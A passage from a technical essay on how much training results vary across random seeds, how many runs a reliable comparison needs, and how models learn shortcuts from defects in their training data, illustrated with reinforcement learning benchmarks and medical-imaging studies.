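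spread = (95th percentile − 5th percentile) / (maximum return − minimum return)

This measure leaves out the five best and five worst runs in a hundred and makes no assumption about the shape of the rest.

For comparison, they trained three supervised models 100 times each, one on handwritten digits, one on the CIFAR-10 pictures and one to locate objects in photographs. The largest spread was 5%. For the reinforcement learning algorithms, they averaged the spread over the 21 tasks on which every algorithm in a wider comparison could make progress, and got about 29% for PPO and 20% for SAC. The reinforcement learning figures are shares of the possible return and the supervised ones are shares of the possible accuracy, so the ratio between them is only a rough guide. Still, none of the supervised runs collapsed, while many reinforcement learning runs did on some control tasks.

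Scores probably vary more between seeds in deep reinforcement learning than in image classification partly because later rewards in a control task depend on earlier steps. Summers and Dinneen's image classifiers disagreed on about a tenth of the test pictures but had almost equal accuracy, because each model's extra errors on some pictures were offset by extra correct answers on others. In a control task, an agent that never gets the pendulum upright also loses the reward for balancing it.

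### What narrows the spread

Bjorck and colleagues' diagnosis suggested a repair. They divided the features in the last hidden layer of the network by their overall length, so that the layer's output always has size 1 and the raw actions cannot easily grow very large:

normalised features = features / ‖features‖

With this change in both the policy and the value network, the standard deviation on the walking task fell from 350 to 7, and the average return rose from 769 to 962. Two other common remedies, limiting the size of each update and raising the learning rate slowly from zero, both left the standard deviation on that task above 400. A low spread doesn't help if the agents all perform badly. One alternative reduced the average standard deviation from 181 to 105 but also lowered the average return from 405 to 279.

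They then combined normalisation with a penalty on large raw actions and an extra learning task for the image network. After this first round of changes, four of the five tasks that still varied most had sparse rewards. This fits the idea that finding a rare reward is a source of variation separate from unstable network outputs. With further changes for tasks with sparse rewards, the average standard deviation over 21 tasks fell to less than a third of its original value.

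The same fix does not work for every algorithm. Tanaka and Mahmood added the normalisation to PPO and SAC, alone or with a second kind that rescales each layer. The spread narrowed or performance rose on many tasks with PPO, but the spread mostly stayed the same or grew with SAC. They kept each algorithm's other settings at their defaults, so SAC might still benefit after retuning.

Switching to a different algorithm made a larger difference. TD-MPC learns a model of how the environment responds to actions and uses it to plan a few steps ahead, with a value function to estimate the return after that. The table compares TD-MPC and its successor, TD-MPC2, with PPO and SAC over the last 100,000 steps of training. Its figures are percentages of the maximum return.

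| | PPO | SAC | TD-MPC | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 10 million | 1 million | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Median run (48 tasks) | 30.5% | 32.1% | 48.6% | 50.2% |
| 5th-percentile run (48 tasks) | 21.1% | 25.9% | 41.6% | 38.7% |
| Spread (21 tasks) | 33.4% | 25.3% | 10.5% | 17.5% |

TD-MPC's nearly worst runs did better than the median runs of PPO and SAC, after less training. The four algorithms differ in too many ways for the comparison to show which feature is responsible. TD-MPC's successor has a slightly better median but a wider spread. Even a spread of 10.5% is twice the largest in the supervised experiments. The spread leaves out 27 of the 48 tasks, because an algorithm that always fails has a very small spread. On 17 of the 48, even TD-MPC's 95th-percentile run stayed below a fifth of the maximum.

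An algorithm can also improve a great deal without becoming more consistent. Tanaka and Mahmood trained two algorithms, DQN and its later extension Rainbow, 100 times each on five Atari video games. At the end of training, Rainbow's median score was more than three times DQN's, and Rainbow's near-worst runs generally beat DQN's near-best. But the spreads were similar, at 20.8% for Rainbow and 23.6% for DQN. With such a large gap in scores, the seed is unlikely to change which algorithm looks better. The seed matters more in close comparisons, where the number of runs a developer needs depends on the spread.

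### Differences between agents and between episodes

A score can vary for a reason that has nothing to do with training. The same trained agent may do well in one episode and badly in the next, because the environment or its own choice of actions contains chance. If yᵢⱼ is the score of agent i in episode j, it can be written as

yᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + eᵢⱼ

where μ is the average for the recipe, aᵢ is how much better or worse agent i is, and eᵢⱼ is the luck of the episode. The average of one agent over m episodes then has variance σₐ² + σₑ²/m, where σₐ² is the variance between agents and σₑ² the variance between episodes of one agent. Playing more episodes shrinks only the second term. With one episode per agent, the two sources are impossible to tell apart.

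Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Play Again*, separated the differences between trained agents from the variation in each agent's own scores. They trained ten agents with each of three algorithms on each of five Atari games, then had every agent play its game 100 times. For one combination of game and algorithm, all ten agents were about equally good, with nearly the same distribution of scores. Someone who had sampled only a few scores from each agent would have seen differences and might have blamed the seed.

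On Breakout, the scores of agents trained with PPO spanned nearly the full range of the first level. Clary and colleagues report an average of 209.3 with a standard error of 3.2. If that standard error was calculated from all 1,000 games, the standard deviation of a single game's score is about 3.2 · √1000, or roughly 100 points. The average is estimated precisely, but the score in any one game may be very different.

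Two peaks in a chart of scores can come from differences between agents or from variation within a single agent. In Space Invaders, the peaks appeared only when Clary and colleagues pooled the ten agents, so they came from differences between agents. In Q\*bert, single agents trained with an algorithm called A2C had two peaks each, and their average score of about 2,425 was among the scores they reached least often. The other two algorithms did not produce this pattern, so the game was probably not the cause. A developer who wants a reliable product can train several agents and keep the best one for Space Invaders, but in Q\*bert with A2C, the chosen agent would still play both good and bad games.

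Both kinds of variation also appear outside Atari. Bjorck and colleagues found that chance differences between test episodes contributed little to the variation compared with differences between their trained agents. In the drone experiment by Haridevan and colleagues, every agent flew the same episodes, so the spread across seeds came from differences between the agents.

Results on a real robot also vary because no two attempts are quite alike. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) tested policies on a low-cost robot arm and found that the same trained policy did not score the same twice. Four ACT policies trained with different seeds on the same number of demonstrations differed no more than repeated tests of a single policy would. Four SmolVLA policies trained with different seeds on 50 demonstrations succeeded in 3, 9, 3 and 6 of 10 attempts. If all four had been equally good, chance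 would give a standard deviation of about 1.6 successes, so a result of 9 stands out. The SmolVLA policies differed in whether the arm started to move at all.

These robot policies learned from recorded demonstrations, so the differences between seeds cannot be explained by policies collecting their own training data. Training on fixed data evidently does not guarantee a small spread between seeds in control tasks. Once a policy is running, its actions still determine its next observations, and if the arm stays still, the policy keeps receiving the same scene as input.

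### Poor tuning and faulty code

Poor settings or faulty code could also produce erratic results, and experiments by Henderson and colleagues give this some support. They ran three public implementations of DDPG on HalfCheetah with matching settings and got average returns of 4,198, 2,771 and 1,573. The implementations differed in details that published descriptions of the algorithm often leave out. Network size could matter even more. On Hopper, PPO averaged 2,790 with two policy layers of 64 units and 61 with layers of 400 and 300 units. The standard errors over five seeds were 62 and 33, so chance can't plausibly explain the gap.

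When an algorithm's published score differs from its score in different code, the difference may therefore come from the code or settings rather than the seed. But neither can explain differences among runs that share both. Islam and colleagues describe the settings for their ten runs as the best they had found, while Henderson and colleagues report the same test and call the settings defaults, so it is unclear how well tuned the agents were. Tanaka and Mahmood used one set of default PPO settings for all 59 tasks, so a version tuned for the pendulum might well fail in fewer than 30% of runs.

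Settings also change how much the seed matters. When Henderson and colleagues varied the size of ACKTR's policy network on Hopper, the standard error over five seeds was 66 with two layers of 64 units and 946 with three layers of 100, 50 and 25. Multiplying by √5 gives standard deviations between runs of about 150 and 2,100. Five runs give only a rough estimate of either, but the difference is very large. The repair to the walking agent also implies that the spread depends on the particular recipe and task, and that better engineering can sometimes remove most of it. Bjorck and colleagues conclude that high variation is not necessarily inherent to reinforcement learning, though it can still be common in the recipes that people use.

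When a reinforcement learning run fails, the cause could be a bug, a bad setting or bad luck, and a developer has to train more agents to find out which. Irpan expected to reproduce a published algorithm in two or three weeks, but it took six because of several software bugs. The test task was to balance a single pendulum, with a reward that rose steadily as the pendulum approached vertical. After Irpan had fixed the bugs, three of ten runs still failed, though they differed only in their seeds. Irpan writes that in supervised learning, a 30% failure rate would be strong evidence of a bug.

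## Telling a real improvement from a lucky seed

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned language models to reason in Greek. Accuracy barely changed, so they spent several weeks building five more training sets and comparing the scores. Then they ran one recipe with three seeds and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point gap between the best and worst runs was larger than every difference they had been trying to explain.

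### Spread, standard error and test-set error

A result such as "73.8 ± 2.5" can mean several things, and authors do not always state which one they mean. The table separates three quantities that are often confused. In the formulas, xᵢ is the score of run i, x̄ is the average of n runs, p is the share of questions that one model answers correctly, and m is the number of questions.

| Quantity | Formula | Question it answers |
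|---|---|---|
| Spread between runs | s = √( Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1) ) | How far from the average might another run land? |
| Standard error of the average | s / √n | How precisely do these runs determine the recipe's average? |
| Test-set error | √( p(1 − p) / m ) | How much might one model's score change with other questions of the same kind? |

For the three Greek runs, the spread is 4.4 points, so the standard error is 4.4/√3, or about 2.5 points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos put the margin due to the choice of questions at ±3.4 points. If that is a 95% margin, the test-set error is about 1.7 points. The formula in the table only approximates this error, because their score averages three subjects. Reporting only the test-set error would leave out the larger source of uncertainty, the variation between runs.

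Adding runs shrinks the standard error of the average but not the spread between runs. It also doesn't reduce the test-set error, because every run is tested on the same questions. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, so a 95% interval for the average extends 4.30 standard errors each way instead of the usual 1.96. For the Greek recipe, that interval runs from about 63 to 85.

A score from a small test set can be far from a model's true accuracy. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book on training language models with rewards, gives the 95% margin of error when accuracy is near one half as ±16.3 percentage points with 36 questions, ±4.4 with 500 and ±3.1 with 1,000. The book also reports that one saved version of a search agent scored 66.7% on about 36 trivia questions and 55.6% on 500.

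Sometimes the test set matters more than the seed. *Beyond Differences* (2026) compares methods for estimating treatment effects. On one measure, the choice of test examples accounted for a median of 88% of the variance in the differences between methods, so running more seeds would have helped little.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose a developer trains two recipes n times each, and both have a spread of σ. Each average has variance σ²/n, so the difference between the averages has a standard error of

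SE = √(σ²/n + σ²/n) = σ · √(2/n)

A test at the 5% level calls the difference real if it is larger than z₁ · SE, where z₁ = 1.96. Two equally good recipes will pass that test by luck 5% of the time. Power is the chance that the test detects a gain that does exist. If the true gain is δ, the observed differences scatter around δ, and 80% of them lie above δ − z₂ · SE, where z₂ = 0.84. For 80% power, that point has to sit exactly at the threshold:

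δ − z₂ · σ√(2/n) = z₁ · σ√(2/n)

Solving for n gives the number of runs per method:

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)² · σ² / δ²

Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many runs. When scores have a spread of 5 points between runs, detecting a 5-point gain takes about 16 runs per method, a 3-point gain about 44 and a 2-point gain about 98.

Verma gets nearly the same figures (16, 44 and about 99) using a measured spread of about 5 points. The formula needs the spread between independent runs, not the variation between checkpoints (saved versions of one run) or the test-set error. A 5-point gain after three runs is labelled "defensible" in a caption in the book but only "suggestive" in the table itself. The table's rating is more accurate, because three runs per method would detect such a gain only about 23% of the time.

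Reducing the variation between seeds often takes less compute than running more seeds. In one of Verma's comparisons, the results of a model stored in 4-bit numbers varied a third as much between seeds as those of the 16-bit version, which cut the number of runs needed from 56 to about 7. Verma had claimed from a single seed that the 4-bit version was as accurate as the 16-bit one, but withdrew the claim after doing this calculation.

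Too few runs also exaggerate the gains that pass the test. With three runs per method and a standard deviation of 5 points, the threshold is 1.96 · 5 · √(2/3), or about 8 points. A true gain of 2 points can pass only if chance raises the measured gain to at least 8 points, four times its real size.

The opposite mistake is to treat a non-significant result as evidence of no difference. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) compared a training method with several rivals using five seeds and found no significant difference on one noisy task. A simulation based on those runs showed that five seeds could easily miss a real difference. If the rivals' worst-case scores were 1.5 times the method's (larger is worse), a test would detect the difference 33% of the time with five seeds, 69% with ten and 84% with fifteen. With fifteen seeds, the method beat every rival at p < 0.002.

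### When the assumptions fail

In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) estimated how often runs split into two apparently different groups, as Henderson and colleagues' ten runs did. They took 42 runs of one version of DDPG on HalfCheetah, repeatedly drew two groups at random and tested for a difference. With five runs per group, Welch's t-test, which allows the groups to have different spreads, falsely found a difference slightly more than 5% of the time.

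A bootstrap test gave false alarms about 10% of the time. It draws new samples from the observed runs, with repeats allowed, and measures how much the average varies between samples. It assumes that the observed runs represent the possible ones, which five runs often don't, although it doesn't assume a bell curve. Colas and colleagues advise against using it with fewer than 20 runs.

They also used the power calculation to plan a comparison of two DDPG variants. A pilot with five seeds each gave average returns of 3,523 and 4,905, with spreads of 1,341 and 990. The difference was not significant (p = 0.1), but a test with five seeds had a 51% chance of missing a real difference of that size. They calculated that ten seeds would cut that risk to 19%. With ten seeds, the averages were 3,690 and 5,323, and the difference was significant (p = 0.0037). Their calculation was for a test of a gain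 in one direction only, and the two-sided formula above gives about 12 seeds.

A pilot of five runs can mislead the planner because it often underestimates the spread. In one of the paper's simulated cases, the correct number was 17 runs per method, but a pilot with ordinary bad luck would have led the planner to choose 7. The paper recommends at least 20 pilot runs, but a team that can do 20 runs of each algorithm may not need a separate pilot. An easier precaution is to set δ to the smallest gain worth having, rather than the gain seen in the pilot, and to assume a generous spread.

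The formula works best when scores cluster around a single average, and the pendulum task, where about 30% of PPO runs failed, breaks that condition. The chance that five seeds include no failure is

0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17

so about one team in six would see five good runs and never learn of the problem. It takes nine runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Five clean runs are weak evidence of reliability in general, because a recipe that fails 45% of the time would still produce them about once in twenty tries.

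Failed runs also create false gains. Suppose two teams use this same recipe with five seeds each, and a failed run scores 0 while a good one scores 100. In about 16% of such comparisons, one team has no failures and the other has at least two, so their average scores differ by at least 40 points even though the recipes are identical.

### Reporting the best run

Some papers report only the best of several runs. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of five runs of the same recipe scores on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 5 points, that adds 5.8 points by chance alone. The average gain is 0.56 standard deviations for the best of two runs and 1.54 for the best of ten. Submitting only the best of several results to a leaderboard inflates scores in the same way.

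Reporting the best of five runs for both methods still favours the less consistent one. If two methods have the same average score but standard deviations of 5 and 2 points, their best runs will differ by about 3.5 points on average.

Choosing the best of five runs is reasonable when a developer wants one good model to use. The best run's score supports a claim about that model but not about the training recipe. The developer should also test the model on new questions, because some of its lead may have come from luck with the old ones.

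### A hundred runs of five algorithms

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, measured how much published rankings in reinforcement learning depend on luck. They used Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games that gives an agent only two to three hours of play on each. Most earlier papers had used three or five runs, but Agarwal and colleagues trained five well-known algorithms 100 times on every game. They then repeatedly drew smaller sets of those runs to see what a team with fewer runs would have reported.

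Researchers usually summarize results on the benchmark with a median. They rescale each game's scores so that random play gets 0 and an average human gets 1, average the runs within each game, and take the median across games. With few runs, this median is both noisy and biased, meaning that its average over many repeats of the experiment would still differ from the true median.

A small example shows how running each game only once can bias the median score across games. Suppose game A always scores 0.2, game C always scores 1.0, and game B scores 0 or 0.6 with equal probability. Game B's true average is 0.3, so the median of the three games' true averages is also 0.3. With a single run of each game, the median is 0.2 when B scores 0 and 0.6 when B scores 0.6. The single-run median therefore averages 0.4, which is 0.1 too high.

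Agarwal and colleagues found that using five runs instead of 100 overstated the median score of one algorithm, SPR, by 0.03. That error is about 36% of SPR's average lead over another algorithm, DrQ(ε). The size and direction of the bias depended on the algorithm, so it does not cancel out in a comparison.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" estimated that reliable medians on the Atari 100k benchmark need 50 to 100 runs, not the 20 or 30 that many researchers considered enough. It tested this by comparing the SPR algorithm with a copy whose scores were raised by a fixed percentage. Detecting a 25% improvement took 25 runs, and detecting a 10% improvement took 100. With the copy's scores left unchanged, even two sets of 100 runs could differ by 20%.

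Agarwal and colleagues' data contradicted some published rankings. The algorithm DER was probably better than OTR, although its published score was lower. CURL's reported score was higher than DER's partly because it came from a protocol based on maximum scores. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, its result was far above CURL's reported score.

Few laboratories have the computing power for 100 runs. Even five runs on the full set of more than 50 Atari games can take over 1,000 days of GPU time. Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend summarizing results with the interquartile mean, which needs fewer runs. It pools the scores of all runs on all games, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. With ten runs on each of 26 games, it averages the middle 130 of 260 scores. A few games with extreme scores can't dominate it the way they can dominate an ordinary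 mean, and it uses far more of the data than a median does.

They pair the interquartile mean with a stratified bootstrap interval. A program randomly draws from each game's runs, with repeats allowed, calculates the interquartile mean, and does this many times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Pooling games gives the bootstrap more data than Colas and colleagues had on one task. In a check against 200 runs of DER, the intervals were reliable with as few as ten runs per game, but too narrow with three.

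These methods also cast doubt on many claimed advances on other benchmarks. On a set of simulated control tasks, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they were reported to beat. On Procgen, a set of 16 video games, a run of an algorithm called UCB-DrAC had only a 40% to 50% chance of outscoring a run of its predecessor, PLR, on a random game. The newer method could still have a higher average score, because this probability ignores the size of each win, but a user could not count on it to do better.

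The choice of summary statistic can change a ranking. Agarwal and colleagues found that some algorithms ranked differently by median than by interquartile mean. They also suggest plotting the share of each algorithm's runs above every possible score, which shows the scores at which each algorithm is ahead.

### What the intervals leave out

Tanaka and Mahmood object that researchers often read such an interval as a measure of reliability. The interval measures how precisely the experimenters know a typical score, so adding runs shrinks it towards zero but does not change the risk that the next run fails.

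The interquartile mean can make this worse, because it drops the lowest scores. If 30 of 100 runs on a single task score 0 and the other 70 score 100, the ordinary average is 70. The interquartile mean discards 25 of the failures and 25 of the successes, and the remaining 5 failures and 45 successes average 90. If only 25 runs had failed, the interquartile mean would be 100.

The interquartile mean can still be appropriate for comparing algorithms across many games, the purpose Agarwal and colleagues designed it for. Their plot of the whole distribution would also reveal the failures. Tanaka and Mahmood reply that the plot combines many tasks, and that separate plots for each task and algorithm would be too many to read. They prefer their own 5th-to-95th-percentile range, calculated for each task.

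Estimating the range of results from individual runs also takes many runs. With five runs, there is a 77% chance that none comes from the worst 5%. A researcher choosing between algorithms can use the interval for the average, but someone who will train once and put the result on a robot needs to know about the bad runs.

### Models that developers train only once

Developers of language models can repeat a training run a few times at moderate sizes. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) used three seeds for most comparisons of models with up to 3.1 billion parameters, and *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) used two or three for many of its models with 7 billion. Developers of large models often object that they cannot train a model 16 times, let alone 98, and for the largest models the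 cost rules out even two or three runs.

Whether a single trained model is enough evidence depends on the claim. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes an artifact, meaning one trained model, from the procedure that produced it. A bank choosing between two finished models needs to know only how those models behave, and a large enough test can show that. But a claim that one training method is better than another is about procedures, and comparing one model from each cannot separate the effect of the method from chance variation between training runs.

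Sellam and colleagues trained the language model BERT 25 times so that researchers could study the training procedure. On most tasks, the original BERT scored within the range of the 25 new models, but it beat all of them at recognising duplicate questions and did worse on a reading test. Differences in training setup may partly explain these two results, but anyone who had studied only the original could have mistaken its oddities for effects of the training procedure.

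Developers can repeat a comparison with small models and check that the gain exceeds the spread between seeds. A factorial design can save runs by testing several changes at once. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) trained small language models in 16 combinations of design choices, with two seeds for each. Each choice was switched on in 16 of the 32 runs and off in the other 16, so every comparison used all the runs. The estimate of the noise, in units of loss, was 0.0102 when inferred indirectly from a single seed and 0.0036 when calculated from repeated runs.

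Applying the result to a large model assumes that both the gain and the spread carry over. The spread can change even when model size is fixed. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) found up to three times as much variation between seeds at higher learning rates or with smaller batches. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) examined whether gains carry over by testing, across 25 datasets, how often small models rank training datasets in the same order as models with 1 billion parameters do. The rankings agreed more often on benchmarks where the differences between models were large compared with the noise (correlation 0.79). A developer with few runs can therefore benefit a lot from choosing a less noisy measure.

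**Checkpoints of one run.** Heineman and colleagues also looked for a substitute for repeated training. They trained ten models with different initial weights and ten with different data orders, then measured how much scores varied over the last checkpoints of a single run. Benchmarks that varied a lot between checkpoints also varied a lot between seeds (R² = 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order, where 1 is a perfect match). Checkpoints are therefore useful for finding noisy benchmarks, but Verma is right not to count them as extra runs in the power formula, because no checkpoint can show that another seed would have led to a failed run.

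When two models answer the same questions, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing them question by question. Suppose two models answer 1,000 questions and both score near 80%. The new model alone is right on 60 questions and the old model alone on 40, so the new model leads by 2 points. The standard error of that lead is 1.8 points if the scores are treated as independent, but 1.0 if it is calculated from the differences on each question, because questions on which the models agree no longer add noise. Pairing reduces only the test-set error and does not show how another seed would have performed.

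Pairing seeds can reduce that variation too, if the same seed tends to help or hurt both methods. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, works out the effect. If both methods have spread σ and their scores correlate by ρ across n shared seeds, the variance of the average difference is

2σ²(1 − ρ) / n

With a correlation of 0.9, pairing would cut the number of runs needed to detect a 2-point gain from 98 to about 10. Pairing makes no difference if there is no correlation, and it makes the estimate less precise if the correlation is negative. In Sharma's economic simulator, the correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.99, so pairing helped a great deal.

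Pairing probably helps much less in ordinary neural network training. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, language models that shared their initial weights or their data order varied almost as much as models that shared neither. Their figures imply correlations of only about 0.1 to 0.2, and these estimates are uncertain because there were only five models per condition. Pairing is more promising when both versions start from the same pretrained model, as in one of the designs Sellam and colleagues describe.

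Pairing also cannot make very small samples conclusive. *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026) points out that even if one method wins on all five shared seeds, the commonly used Wilcoxon signed-rank test cannot reach p < 0.05. If the methods performed equally well, each seed would be equally likely to favor either one, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2⁵, or 0.0625.

Fine-tuning takes far less compute than pretraining, so developers can often repeat it with different random seeds. The spread in the results shows how much the fine-tuning seed matters for one particular pretrained model. Measuring the effect of the pretraining seed would require more pretrained models, because all of these runs start from the same one.

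The three Greek runs have this limit, since they all started from the same Qwen model. They also give only a rough estimate of the spread. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that, with a spread of 4.4 points and 90% power, detecting their largest effect of 6.3 points would take about 11 seeds per recipe, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. But three runs give a 95% interval for the spread of 2.3 to 27.7 points. Under the same formula, that means detecting the larger effect could take anywhere from 3 to about 400 seeds per recipe. The runs were enough to show that single-run comparisons were unsafe, but not to plan a better experiment. They may even understate the problem, since with a spread of 4.4 points, two single runs would have to differ by about 12 points to pass a 5% test.

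One accuracy effect did pass a first significance test. Kirouane and Petrocheilos had trained 15 versions of the Qwen model during the project. The six trained only on examples with written-out reasoning averaged 73.6, and the nine that also trained on ordinary conversations in a second stage averaged 66.7. Only about 0.08% of random regroupings of the 15 versions would produce a gap this large. But the versions also used different editions of the training data, and when the test allowed for that, the p-value rose to 0.125. The adjusted test had so few possible regroupings that its p-value could not have been below 0.0625. The effect is plausible, but a new experiment with balanced data would be needed to confirm it.

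Some effects are large enough that one run is convincing. The original Qwen model wrote its reasoning in Greek for none of 1,000 Greek questions, while the fine-tuned versions did so for about 98%. The three seeds whose accuracy differed by 7.7 points gave nearly the same result on this measure. Verma also accepts a single run for measurements such as processing speed, which can be averaged over many prompts, but not for a 2-point gain in accuracy.

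## Defects that models learn from their training data

Repeating training with different random seeds can't correct a fault that every run shares. If a wrong cue helps models fit the training data, models trained with twenty different seeds will all depend on it, and their scores may be very similar.

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not where people will use the model. With some datasets, a model can score as well on the held-out test without a shortcut as with one, and models trained with different seeds may then use different shortcuts. With others, a model that ignores the shortcut scores lower than one that uses it. D'Amour and colleagues call this second case a structural failure, and every model trained well on such data will use the shortcut.

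A held-out test exposes overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples, but not a shortcut, because the held-out examples contain the same cue as the training examples.

### Ink marks on skin

Doctors sometimes draw on the skin around a mole that worries them. Their suspicion may rest on things the photograph doesn't show, so the ink adds real information about the diagnosis. Suppose 60% of the melanomas in a training set have ink around them, against 6% of the harmless moles. If the ink depends only on the diagnosis, then

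odds of melanoma with ink = odds from the lesion's appearance × (0.60 / 0.06)

If a lesion looks equally likely to be malignant or benign, ink in the photograph raises the odds of malignancy from 1 to 10, which raises the probability from 50% to 91%. That is correct for photographs from the same source as the training data, so a model that ignored the ink would make more mistakes on the held-out test. In a clinic that marks every lesion before photographing it, the ink carries no information and the correct probability is still 50%.

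In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler and colleagues (2019) tested a network that was approved in Europe as a medical device and had been trained on more than 120,000 skin images. They photographed 130 lesions without ink and again with violet surgical markings, then cropped the marked pictures to remove the ink.

| Photographs | Melanomas caught (of 23) | False alarms (of 107 harmless moles) | AUC |
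|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| Marked | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen diseased case above a randomly chosen healthy one. Ink lowered the AUC only slightly but more than tripled the false alarms, so someone who looked only at the AUC would have missed most of the problem. The ink raised the scores of both melanomas and harmless moles, which mostly preserved their order but pushed many harmless moles over the fixed threshold for an alarm.

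The same lesions appear with and without ink, so the comparison isolates the effect of the marking. Winkler and colleagues suggest that the effect arose because marked melanomas were common in the training images, but they did not test this. The network also did better on cropped images than on the original unmarked photographs, so something else around the lesions may have caused errors, or the closer view may have helped.

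### Hospital identity in chest X-rays

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems. The share of images labeled as pneumonia was 34.2% for Mount Sinai in New York, 1.2% for the National Institutes of Health and 1.0% for Indiana.

With rates this unequal, a model could score well on a mixture of Mount Sinai and NIH images without looking at the lungs. Imagine that it gives every Mount Sinai image a high score and every NIH image a low one. Let a be the share of pneumonia cases that come from Mount Sinai, and b the share of images without pneumonia that do. A random pair of one sick and one healthy patient is in the right order if the sick one comes from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH, which has probability a(1 − b). If both come from the same hospital,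 the scores tie, and a tie counts as half. Adding these up gives

AUC = ½ + (a − b)/2

The test set had 8,388 images from Mount Sinai and 22,062 from NIH. At the rates above, about 2,870 of the Mount Sinai images and 270 of the NIH images show pneumonia, so a is about 0.91 and b about 0.20. The formula gives an AUC of 0.86. Zech and colleagues ran this trivial model and measured 0.861.

Their real network, trained on images from both hospitals, scored 0.931 on the pooled images. It scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. Networks trained on only one hospital's images scored about the same on that hospital (0.802 for Mount Sinai and 0.750 for NIH). The high pooled score came largely from comparisons between images from different hospitals.

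A separate network could identify the hospital for more than 99.9% of Mount Sinai and NIH images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the picture to mark left or right. Covering the token would not have hidden the hospital, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty.

A network can recognise the hospital, but a pneumonia detector may not use that information. To test whether it does, Zech and colleagues assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with 5% pneumonia overall but different rates at the two hospitals. The "hospital alone" column below shows the result of applying the formula to those rates.

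| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC from hospital alone | AUC on held-out images | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The held-out score rose as the hospital became a better predictor of the diagnosis, but the score at Indiana did not. It is less clear whether unequal rates also made the networks worse at Indiana, because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the 95% intervals for the first and third rows overlap (0.552 to 0.730 and 0.645 to 0.819).

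Training and using a model at a single hospital doesn't remove the problem either. At Mount Sinai, the emergency department and the inpatient wards used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network told their images apart without error. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%).

### COVID-19 detectors

In 2020 many teams trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They often took the positive images from one collection and the negative ones from another, so a model that recognised only which collection an image came from would have a nearly perfect AUC.

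DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built one dataset from 112,120 NIH images and 408 images taken mostly from scientific publications and websites. They built another from two Spanish collections from the same region, which they expected to contain fewer misleading differences. Models trained on either dataset had an AUC above 0.99 on held-out images from the same dataset. When they were tested on the other dataset, the AUC fell to 0.76 in one direction and 0.70 in the other.

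DeGrave and colleagues tested some other possible causes of the drop. Simpler networks did no better. The positive labels might also have meant different things, since a published X-ray usually shows visible disease, while a patient with a positive laboratory test may have clear lungs. The drop remained when they counted only patients in whom a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

The researchers then edited individual images. Replacing the left-right marker on a negative X-ray with the one from a positive X-ray raised the network's estimated probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to about 50%. The reverse swap lowered the estimate for the positive X-ray only from over 99.9% to about 99%, so the marker was not the network's only evidence. Both changes were much larger than those from swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the shoulders in another negative image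 to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive images, also raised the estimate, but only to just under 1%.

Even the scores of 0.76 and 0.70 may overstate what the networks had learned about the disease. Networks could detect a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam almost as well in one dataset as in the other. If either is related to COVID-19 in both datasets, a detector can use it and still pass a test at a new hospital.

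### Cues, labels, gaps and faulty text

The medical cases mostly involve misleading cues. Training data can also contain wrong labels, lack certain groups or situations, or include nearly random text. Each of these defects affects the held-out score differently.

| Defect | Effect on the held-out score | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading cue | Too high | Changing only the cue, or testing where it no longer predicts the answer |
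| Random label errors | Too low | Having experts relabel a sample |
| Systematic label errors | Too high | Comparison with an independent standard |
| Missing group or situation | Little or none | A separate score for that group |
| Faulty text | Training may fail before there is a model to test | The loss during training |

Random label errors can do less harm than the test suggests. If a tenth of yes-or-no labels are wrong at random, a perfect model scores about 90% on a held-out test with the same error rate. The correct answer is still the most common label for each kind of input, so a model can learn it from enough examples. Systematic errors are more dangerous because the model learns them, and they are scored as correct when the test labels contain them too.

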